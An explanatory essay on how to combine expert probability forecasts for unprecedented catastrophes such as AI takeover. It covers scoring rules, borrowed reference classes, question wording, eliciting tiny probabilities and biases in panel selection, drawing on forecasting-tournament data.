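# Aggregating expert forecasts for events with no historical base rate

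## Why a missing base rate makes forecasts hard to combine

Forecast aggregation combines several people's probability estimates for the same event into one. Economists and meteorologists have done it for decades, and from 2010 the US intelligence community sponsored large forecasting tournaments that produced new methods. Most of the evidence comes from questions whose outcomes become known within weeks or months.

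One-off catastrophes are disasters that have not happened before and would happen at most once or a few times, such as an engineered pandemic that ends civilisation or an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Nobody can work out how often such events happen from a count of zero, and no forecaster has a record of predicting them. People still have to decide how much to spend on preventing them, and those decisions depend on somebody's probability, even if it is never written down.

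### Probabilities, odds and scores

Suppose five forecasters estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100, meaning an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of people die within five years. They answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 30%. Real people disagree this much. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project with 22 participants in which the worried group put the risk from AI at 25% and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%.

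Probabilities this small are easier to handle as odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Odds as a decimal | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | 0.005 | −5.29 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 0.020 | −3.89 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 0.111 | −2.20 |
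| 30% | 3 to 7 | 0.429 | −0.85 |

On the log-odds scale, 50% is zero, and differences between very small probabilities are spread out. The step from 0.1% to 0.5% is larger on this scale (1.61) than the step from 10% to 30% (1.35), although it is only 0.4 percentage points compared with 20. The scale also makes it easier to update on evidence. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is ten times more likely if the event is coming than if it isn't multiplies the odds by ten, whatever they were before, so it always adds the same amount to the log odds.

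Researchers judge forecasters first on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Calibration is necessary but easy to achieve. Where it rains on 20% of days, someone who says "20%" every day is calibrated, but their forecasts are useless for telling rainy days from dry ones.

Scores ask for more. A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster optimizes in expectation by reporting their true belief, and two of them dominate the field. For a yes-or-no question with forecast p:

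- Brier score = (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.
- Logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and there is no worst: the score falls towards minus infinity.

Some papers, including *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), use a two-term Brier score, which adds the error on "yes" to the error on "no" and so doubles every figure. The Brier scores below use the one-term form.

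### What a base rate does in ordinary forecasting

A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past. The reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable when calculating the base rate.

In 2019, forecasters in a US government tournament had to say whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between 20 June and 30 September. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, reproduce two of the answers. One forecaster reasoned about Kim Jong Un's desire for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. The first answer may be perceptive about Kim, but only the second gives a starting point for estimating how often such launches happen. Karvetski and colleagues ran a text classifier over thousands of such rationales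 and found that top forecasters used comparison classes more than others did.

That is a correlation, and good forecasters have other good habits too. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) provides some experimental support. It tested a training module that took less than an hour and began with comparison classes, and found Brier scores 6 to 11% better than in the control condition. The module also taught several other things, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to base rates. Still, a known frequency probably anchors the individual forecaster. It should also bring a group's forecasts closer together, because people who start from the same number have only the particulars of the case left to disagree about.

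Whoever combines the forecasts also needs the base rate, because the same forecasts can imply different evidence, and so a different combined probability, when the base rate changes. For example, two forecasters look at separate evidence and both put the chance of rain tomorrow at 30%. If it rains on 20% of days, each has found evidence that raises the odds of rain from 0.25 to 0.43, a factor of 1.71. Applying that factor twice raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.73, a probability of 42%. If it rains on 40% of days, both have found evidence against rain, and the same calculation gives 22%.

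*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) uses the first half of this example (a 20% base rate, an average forecast of 30%) to argue against the common habit of pushing a pooled forecast towards whichever of zero and one is nearer. Here that habit would push the forecast down when it should go up. The calculation above assumes the forecasters have separate evidence, but real forecasters read many of the same newspapers, so the proper adjustment is usually smaller. Some adjustment can still be right even when the evidence overlaps in what it reveals. In an example from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and two experts each see a different flip. An expert who sees heads should say 2/3. If both see heads, the right answer is 3/4, which is further from the starting value of 1/2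 than either report.

A sensible method of combining forecasts has to include the starting probability. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) requires this, and notes that several existing methods either set the starting probability at one-half or leave it out, although in many applications the base rate is far from one-half.

Past cases are also useful for testing pooling formulas, which are rules for combining several probabilities into one. Anyone with a few hundred resolved questions can see which formula would have scored best and tune its settings, and much of what looks like theory in this field is this kind of tuning. The tournaments that Karvetski and colleagues drew on posed hundreds of questions to thousands of forecasters.

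None of this is available for a one-off catastrophe. The five panellists have no common frequency to start from, so each starts from their general picture of the world, and the aggregator can't tell whether the evidence raised or lowered a panellist's estimate. A forecast of 2% reflects reassuring evidence if the right starting point is 5%, but evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by about two hundred if it is 0.01%. There is also no record of earlier AI catastrophes on which to test a formula for combining the forecasts.

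### Borrowed reference classes

Events with no historical base rate can still have a reference class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues most forcefully that such events lack a good one, but even it calls the problem "a matter of degree, not kind". Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. In car insurance, the estimated risk might vary by about 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder in geopolitics. The essay quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who points out that no country had ever left the euro, but that a forecaster could compare a possible Greek exit to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions.

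An event can be placed in several reference classes, each giving a different frequency, and nothing in the data determines which one is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it arise not only for the frequency interpretation of probability but also for the other main interpretations, including the subjective one, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

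Forecasts about AI illustrate this problem. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected every reference class he could find for human extinction caused by superhuman AI. Here are four of them, with his figures for a fifty-year period.

| Borrowed reference class | Lowest and highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a newly capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
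| Inventions that looked threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Recognised threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The averages in the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Freitas-Groff's starting probability for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The borrowed base rates were supposed to limit disagreement, but this range is wider, in ratio, than the one between the invented panel's lowest and highest answers.

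The row on inventions shows how much an estimate can depend on judgment even within a single class. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the raw frequency is zero, and Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical correction to avoid concluding that the risk is also zero. For n harmless inventions, the correction gives 0.5/(n + 1). Counting eighty individual inventions gives an estimate of 0.6%, while grouping them into seven broad kinds gives 6%, so the choice of grouping changes the estimate about tenfold. In the species row, switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean lowers the average from 6.7% to 0.5%.

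Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps proposing the class it favours. Freitas-Groff finds the complaint informative but still sees value in the exercise, since some classes are more plausible than others and it helps to know which one a high estimate depends on (for AI, mostly the fate of animals after humans arrived). Narayanan and Kapoor are more critical, arguing that animal extinctions and industrial revolutions are not evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which they see as the main uncertainties. Freitas-Groff seems right that comparing classes has some value to an individual thinking the matter through, but it helps an aggregator much less, because an aggregator needs one starting point and the classes give a range of three orders of magnitude.

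### Why small probabilities are hard to check

Forecasters' track records are hard to substitute for a base rate when the events are rare disasters, which happen too seldom to show much about who predicts them well. Track records do work for AI progress. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts partly on the ground that they let people track who predicts that progress accurately.

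If 100 independent events each have a true probability of 1%, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99 to the power 100, or 37%. In that case, a forecaster who gave each event a probability of 0.1%, ten times too low, would see no sign of the mistake. It takes about 300 such events to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one happen, and about 3,000 if the true probability is 0.1%.

Scoring the forecasts does not solve the problem, though the choice of score matters. If the true probability of a disaster is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. An ordinary error, such as a forecast of 40% when the true probability is 50%, worsens it by 0.01. The Brier penalty for the tenfold underestimate of a disaster is therefore more than a hundred times smaller. The expected log score worsens by about 0.014 for the disaster error and 0.020 for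 the ordinary one, so those penalties are of the same order of magnitude.

Under the Brier score, a forecast of zero can even beat a nonzero forecast for an event that sometimes happens. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event that happens one time in ten. A forecaster who calls it impossible still scores better on average than anyone whose forecast is above 20%, because zero is closer to 10% in absolute terms. If the true probability is 1%, zero beats every forecast above 2%. Under the log score, as Karger and colleagues point out, a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens can never recover. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives this reason for using the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters.

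However, the log score has its own bias, because it penalizes underestimating a small probability more than overestimating it. The expected penalty for forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% is about twice the penalty for forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1%. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), working with a true probability of 0.1%, suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. Under the log score, an unsure forecaster who fears the heavier penalty has some reason to err on the high side.

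Narayanan and Kapoor build on this asymmetry. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher under the log score, and a trillion under the Brier score. These figures depend heavily on an odd feature of the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the difference in skill does. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out, and the number drops to roughly a hundred thousand under either score, including about a thousand on events with a true probability below 1%. Calling this kind of error "empirically undetectable", as they do, is therefore too strong. But a thousand resolved questions about very unlikely events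 is still a great many, and real forecasters also differ on ordinary questions, which adds noise.

A single catastrophe provides only one question on which to score forecasters. If it has not happened by 2100, both scores will rank the invented panel from the lowest forecast to the highest, with 0.1% in first place. If it has happened, the order will be reversed, and in either case the ranking will be little evidence of who reasoned well.

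Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100. Ten quiet years then have a probability of about 95% if the panellist who forecasts 30% is right, and 99.99% if the one who forecasts 0.1% is. Observing those years shifts the odds between the two views by about 5%, but the forecasts differ by a factor of 300. The forum essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even a thousand safe years would leave prior opinions unchanged. That holds only if both sides expected the quiet years equally, for instance because both place the danger after some future breakthrough. It fails if the risk is spread evenly, since seven more quiet decades would count noticeably against the 30% forecast. The essay's contrast with asteroids still holds. Astronomers can track orbits and count small impacts, and that evidence bears directly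 on the chance of a large one and brings competing estimates closer together.

### The decisions an aggregator faces

Anyone who wants one number from the five panellists therefore has to make several choices without a resolved case of the same kind to check them against. Before collecting answers, they must settle what counts as the catastrophe and by what date, and whether to ask people who know the subject or people who have forecast other things well. They can keep the panellists apart, show them one another's reasons, or have them debate. They then have to choose a formula for combining the answers and decide whether to push the result away from some starting point or back towards it, which means choosing the starting point too. They may also want to give some panellists more weight, and to reward careful answers decades before the outcome is known. Finally, they have to decide whether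 to publish a single figure, a range, or all five answers.

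## Wording the question and collecting very small probabilities

The choice of event, date and background conditions can move the answer a long way even if the panel stays the same.

A recent example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its respondents are AI experts, the public and superforecasters (generalists who scored highly for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

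### What counts as the event

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gives 70% and the public 35%. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' figure for an AI catastrophe by the same year at 2%.

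These answers are compatible. LEAP defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today means over 800 million deaths. The smaller event requires only fifty deaths, or none if the damage is large enough, and forecasters mostly expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The word "catastrophe" has no standard threshold. A survey of 272 AI experts used it for any event that kills more than a million people or causes more than $100 billion in losses.

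The threshold also affects how much a panel seems to disagree. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Hadshar describes as taking 169 experts and superforecasters through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and superforecasters put it at 9%, about a twofold difference. For human extinction the figures were 6% and 1%, a sixfold difference.

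The XPT counted a fall to 5,000 people as extinction. In a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), Vasco Grilo points out that this means losing 99.99994% of the population. He suspects that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, and suggests also asking about intermediate levels of loss.

Reaching a given death toll is also a different event from an AI takeover. AI systems could gain lasting control while the economy grows and most people survive, and a terrorist could use AI to kill a billion people without any AI system taking control.

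| Wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Any distinction between a bad accident and the end of civilisation |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | A takeover with few deaths, or a decline spread over decades |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | A collapse that leaves millions alive but never recovers |
| Extinction or permanent collapse | A takeover in which people survive and the economy grows |
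| AI takeover | Mass deaths from an accident or attack that leaves humans in control |

The institute faced this problem in its project with 22 worried and sceptical participants. The organisers first wanted a definition that included a permanent dystopia, but after interviewing experts they could not find satisfactory criteria for resolving it. They settled on extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million for at least a million years. This definition is precise but excludes many of the takeovers that worry people. An aggregator who cares about takeover should probably ask about it separately, using observable signs such as who commands the armed forces and whether any government can still shut the systems down. Forecasters would still disagree about borderline cases, but they would be forecasting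 the event the aggregator cares about.

The question also needs to define what counts as a cause. Some LEAP respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI routes as separate risks. If one panellist counts a pandemic that a chatbot helped to design as caused by AI and another doesn't, part of the gap between their forecasts comes from their different definitions.

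Precise wording can exclude relevant events, as another LEAP question shows. It asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The wording was clear on this point, but a reader interested in government control of AI might have wanted the order to count.

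### Dates and conditions

People sometimes change a forecast's deadline when they repeat it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% "within the next decade", and a few lines later restates this as a chance "by 2030". If the risk is spread evenly, 10% over ten years from September 2026 implies about 4.4% by the end of 2030.

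A distant date can even hide most of a disagreement. In the 22-person project, the two camps put AI risk by 2100 at 25% and 0.1%, but gave 40% and 30% when asked about the next 1,000 years. Karger, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, concludes that the camps differ strongly about timing. The 1,000-year question also covered more outcomes, including a halving of the population with a large drop in wellbeing, so the later date can't explain the whole change.

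Forecasters also make assumptions about the world in which the event would occur. LEAP made one of these explicit by asking for the risk of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts answered:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
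|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve in the first column and by five in the others. When no scenario was specified, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If these were the only two scenarios, the first figure would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress and the second 25%. The answers therefore look consistent, although medians need not fit together this well and a middle scenario would change these implied chances.

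The fivefold gap may not be due to faster progress alone, because a world with rapid AI progress might also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries. The same problem arises with an example that *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) uses to illustrate conditional forecasting, which asks how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A forecaster who estimated how often crashes occur in worlds where Democrats win, rather than the effect of the win, could get a different answer, because a weak economy might cause both the win and the crash. The institute says only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the added risk.

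The number of questions multiplies with each condition that varies, so two severity thresholds, three dates and three conditions make eighteen questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts on such combinations from AI models every week, partly because models don't tire. An aggregator using a human panel has to choose the few wordings that matter for the decision.

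### Why small probabilities are unstable

Panellists who understand the question still have to turn "very unlikely" into a number. According to Morris, people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Asking the question therefore changes the belief it is meant to measure.

Szollosi re-examined laboratory findings that had suggested people can both overestimate a rare event when they judge its probability and underweight it when they choose between gambles. Catastrophes complicate this because they are extreme as well as rare. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues note in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* that people typically choose as if they underestimate rare outcomes but overestimate extreme ones.

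Random error is enough to inflate small numbers. In the model behind *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting those that contain the event, but misread each case with some small probability d. If the true frequency is p, they correctly count a share p(1 − d) and wrongly count a share (1 − p)d. The average estimate is therefore

(1 − 2d)p + d.

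With a 5% chance of misreading, an event with a true probability of 0.1% gets an average estimate of 5.1%. A probability of 50% is unchanged, and 95% falls to 90.5%. Nobody can recall past AI catastrophes, so the model doesn't apply literally. But anyone whose true belief is close to zero has much more room, in percentage points, to err upwards than downwards.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

The XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the experts' 6% and 3%. The 5% figure also seemed stable. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reported the same median among 395 Americans for extinction within 100 years.

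The organisers then gave the same graduates a different form. It listed ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants had to fill in X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI-caused extinction fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

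This experiment changed both the answer format and the examples. In a follow-up that Karger describes in Rodriguez and Harris, the researchers removed the lowest examples, and several participants chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant that the risk is tiny, with no particular figure in mind. People can do the same with percentages. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, presented herself as an optimist about AI and gave a 15% chance of extinction.

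Psychologists studying low-likelihood hazards have separately varied the response format and whether people saw comparison risks. People's estimates depended strongly on whether they answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". Comparison risks probably help somewhat, since they reduced gross overestimates of rare events, but they didn't remove the effect of the format.

The format may matter because people perceive the same risk differently depending on how it is written. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that a risk felt about 30 percentage points higher when written as "1 in x" than as a percentage. If "1 in 1,000" feels more alarming than "0.1%", someone who wants to convey that a risk is negligible will choose a much larger x. This is at most part of the explanation, because the experiment comparing the formats used no percentage below 0.1%, and the study's data weakly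 suggest that the difference shrinks for smaller risks.

None of this shows that 1 in 30 million is the better estimate. Reference events can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. Karger stresses that he doesn't know whether such examples help on average, but researchers can test this with rare events whose frequencies are known. Karger and colleagues also propose training forecasters in simulated worlds, where the correct answers to questions about probabilities below 1% are known.

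Experts and superforecasters are probably less susceptible than the public, since many have thought about these risks before or are used to working with probabilities. As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not run the comparison on them. Some evidence suggests that skilled forecasters can make fine distinctions. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, found that forecasters gained most from numerical precision when describing very small probabilities. But his example is the difference between 5% and 2%, and both are far larger than one in a thousand or one in a million.

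A badly designed form can distort forecasts even when the forecasters have clear beliefs. Suppose the invented panel has to answer in whole percentages, and the two lowest forecasters round 0.1% and 0.5% up to 1%. Averaging the panel's log odds and converting the result back to a probability gives 2.1% with the original answers and 3.8% with the rounded ones. If either forecaster rounds down to zero instead, that forecaster's log odds become minus infinity and the pooled estimate is zero, whatever the other four believe.

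A better form would have panellists first choose an order of magnitude (for example, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then a number within it, as Stan Pinsent proposes in a comment on Morris. It could then display the answer as both a percentage and a frequency, such as "0.2%, or 2 in 1,000", and let the panellist revise it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends using several formats and warns against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators. For a panel, that means putting everyone's answers on a common scale before showing them to the group.

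### Checking answers against one another

An aggregator can check whether a panellist's answers are coherent, meaning that they could all be true together, even though it can't check a catastrophe forecast against the outcome. Suppose the panellist who gives 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 also answers some related questions.

| Catastrophe | Answer |
|---|---|
| AI, by 2050 | 3% |
| AI, by 2100 | 2% |
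| Engineered pandemic, by 2100 | 4% |
| Nuclear war, by 2100 | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 6% |

The first two answers contradict each other, because anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. The last answer is at least as large as the answer for each single cause, as it must be. But if the causes are separate, the total should be close to their sum, about 11%. A total of 6% makes sense only if the panellist expects the causes to overlap heavily, for example because AI designs the pandemic or starts the nuclear war.

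Converting answers into rates reveals less obvious oddities. Respondents in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* gave medians of 1%, 5% and 20% for extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years. These rise with time, as they must, but they imply a risk of 1% in the first half-century, 4% in the second if humanity survives the first, and about 2% in each half-century after that. Someone might believe this, but most respondents probably hadn't noticed that their answers implied it.

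The aggregator should show panellists what their answers imply instead of silently correcting the numbers. A program could make the answers for 2050 and 2100 consistent, but it couldn't identify which one was wrong. Pinsent suggests showing panellists messages such as "you think 80% of the biological risk comes from natural pandemics" and letting them change their inputs.

Checks on the pooled figures need more care, because the medians of coherent forecasts can be incoherent. Suppose three people put the risks from AI and from everything else at 1% and 9%, 9% and 1%, and 1% and 1%. The median is 1% for AI and 1% for everything else, but 10% for the total. LEAP avoided one version of this problem by calculating AI's share of the total risk for each respondent before taking the median. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

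Coherence is a weak test of accuracy. AI accounted for 40% of the extinction risk in the graduates' first set of answers (2% out of 5%) and half in the second. Both sets are coherent, since the risk from AI is smaller than the total risk, but they differ by almost six orders of magnitude.

### Splitting an event into causes or steps

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, which they published in 1994, explains why answers about separate causes so often add up to too much. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain strength of evidence in its favour, its support. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

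s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities usually increases its total support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid. In one of their experiments, participants gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three answers added up to 73%.

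Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 98, which gives a probability of 2%. If listing misuse, loss of control and AI-assisted war raises the first figure to 4, the probability becomes 4/102, or about 3.9%. If the question instead lists ways to avoid a catastrophe, such as slower progress, effective regulation and successful safety research, and this doubles the support for "no AI catastrophe" to 196, the probability falls to 2/198, or about 1%. Neither list adds new evidence, so a fair question should give about equal detail to both sides, or to neither.

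Splitting an event into successive steps tends to have the opposite effect. For a catastrophe that follows from loss of control, a panellist might estimate:

- an 80% chance that AI systems capable of causing it exist by 2100;
- if so, a 70% chance that people give them enough freedom to act;
- if so, a 20% chance that some of them escape human control;
- if so, a 20% chance that more than 10% of people die within five years.

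Multiplying the four gives 2.2%. The chain shows where panellists disagree, which a single number can't do. In a comment that Jhrosenberg posted in a discussion of nuclear risk, a forecaster argues that breaking a problem into pieces also makes forecasting easier. Engineers combine steps and alternative causes in fault trees, one of the methods that *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* surveys for existential hazards. Forecasting researchers also use conditional trees to look for informative short-range questions.

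Critics object that multiplying many steps makes almost anything look improbable. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself refute a 2% forecast, but the method has weaknesses. A candidate who survives three stages has shown strength, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than it looked at the start. People are also reluctant to give numbers near 100%. If they say 80% for each of six steps that should be 95%, the product falls from 74% to 26%. The method also leaves out every route to the outcome that skips one of the steps.

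Multiplying the estimates is valid provided that each one is conditional on all the earlier steps. Errors in the estimates can raise or lower the product, depending on how large the probabilities are. In the noise model above, with d at 5%, the four estimates become 77%, 68%, 23% and 23%, and their product rises from 2.2% to 2.8%. A direct estimate of the same risk would rise to 7%. The critics are right that errors push the result down in long chains of likely steps, because noise lowers probabilities above one-half, but in this example the chain is more accurate than the direct estimate.

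It seems best to keep the chain short, state the earlier steps in each question, and add the probability of reaching the outcome by other routes. The panellist should also estimate the outcome's probability directly before seeing the product. If the direct estimate is 7% and the product is 2.8%, the panellist can look for a missing route or a step whose probability should be higher, and may decide that the direct estimate was too high.

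## Choosing the panel: domain experts, superforecasters and AI models

If a panel on AI catastrophe is badly chosen, no one will learn this from outcomes in time to matter, so the choice of panelists can determine the forecast without anyone noticing.

### How headcounts move the answer

Suppose the two lowest answers in the invented panel (0.1% and 0.5%) come from superforecasters and the two highest (10% and 30%) come from AI safety researchers. The median is 2%. If the organiser adds two more superforecasters who also say 0.1% and 0.5%, the median falls to 0.5%. If the organiser instead adds two researchers who say 10% and 30%, it rises to 10%, twenty times as high, even though the original five answers are the same in both cases. Averaging the log odds reduces the difference because it uses every answer and not only the middle one, but it still gives 1.1% with the added superforecasters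 and 4.0% with the added researchers.

Large panels have the same problem. The XPT began with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who summarised its results on biological risk with the Forecasting Research Institute. The table starts from the median forecasts for human extinction, 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. It shows what the pooled median would be if each group's log odds followed a bell curve around its median, with a standard deviation of 2. The middle row uses the number of people in each group who finished the tournament, and the last row swaps those two numbers.

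| Superforecasters | Experts | Pooled median |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 80 | 2.4% |
| 72 | 39 | 1.9% |
| 39 | 72 | 3.3% |

An organiser can remove this dependence by taking each group's median and then combining the medians with openly chosen weights. Equal weights on the log-odds scale give 2.5% regardless of how many people from each group take part. The organiser then has to defend the weights, which is harder than defending the choice of panellists but more honest.

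Discussion among the panellists can't be relied on to close the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group in the XPT materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

### Who ends up on each side

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers, and probably more likely to answer a survey about them. The second tendency can skew the results more when the response rate is low. About 17% of the AI experts contacted for a voluntary survey in 2022 replied. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 300 put the risk at 10% or more and 700 put it lower. If 30% of the first group and 12% of the second reply, the survey gets 90 answers of 10% or more and 84 lower ones. The response rate is 17%, and the median answer is 10% or more, although 70% of the researchers put the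 risk lower. Nobody knows the real reply rates for each group, and sceptics might have been more likely to reply, but we can't rule out either possibility from the survey's median.

The XPT's organisers recruited experts partly from groups where concern about existential risk is common. They contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and they advertised on a forum of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members see AI as a leading threat to humanity. The advertisement, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, asked applicants to start by answering questions about their views on existential risk. Analysts then selected applicants on their credentials (publications and work history), but about 42% of the chosen experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams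 says the biorisk experts were probably more concerned about catastrophes than, for example, people attending a conference on global health security.

The 80 experts also had different specialties. Only 32 were AI experts, and the others worked on pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risks in general. An aggregator who wants specialist knowledge of AI should check how many panelists have it.

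Superforecasters were selected differently. Those in the XPT had earned the title in a 2015 study or had done best in later short-range tournaments, and Hadshar notes that their record is mostly in geopolitics and economics. Many questions in those fields are about whether something dramatic will happen by a certain date, and the answer is usually no. The tournaments may therefore have favoured people who are slow to expect upheaval. They would have deserved their good scores, but the same habit could mislead them about a technology that changes quickly.

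Forecasters with strong track records can still disagree about AI risk. Commenters on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with excellent tournament results, gives much higher estimates of AI risk than the XPT's superforecasters. One commenter warned that the two groups had answered differently worded questions, but thought the gap was too large for wording to explain. Samotsvety is also subject to selection effects, since its members chose to work together and have ties to the same movement as many of the experts.

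### Dropout

Readers discussing the XPT's results put the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, and the headcounts match. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of two versions of the tournament's report, quotes the published version's count of 72 superforecasters and 39 experts who completed all four stages. That means 17 of 89 superforecasters (19%) and 41 of 80 experts (51%) dropped out. The combined rate is 34%, the same as the overall rate in the organisers' 2023 report.

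The difference isn't surprising, because superforecasters already take part in long tournaments as a hobby or a job, while for specialists this one meant months of unfamiliar work on top of a career. If the experts who left held the same views as those who stayed, their departure changes only the number of experts, as in the table above. But if the less interested experts were also less worried, their departure also raises the experts' median. The organisers published no formal analysis of this.

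Dropout can also mean that an estimate is based on very few people. Only 7 of the 14 biorisk experts completed the final survey. Their combined estimate for extinction from natural and engineered pathogens by 2100 was 1.01%, compared with 0.012% for superforecasters. With seven respondents, each median behind the experts' figure is one person's answer. Williams checked that the shifts in opinion between the first and final surveys also appeared among people who completed both. That rules out dropout as the cause of the shifts, but the seven experts who stayed may still have differed from the seven who left.

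### Does selection discredit the experts?

Someone who investigates a danger and finds it real has a reason to keep working on it, while someone who finds it overblown will probably move on. The specialists who remain may therefore be worried partly because of what they learned. Excluding them for being worried also introduces a selection effect, because it removes people for their conclusions.

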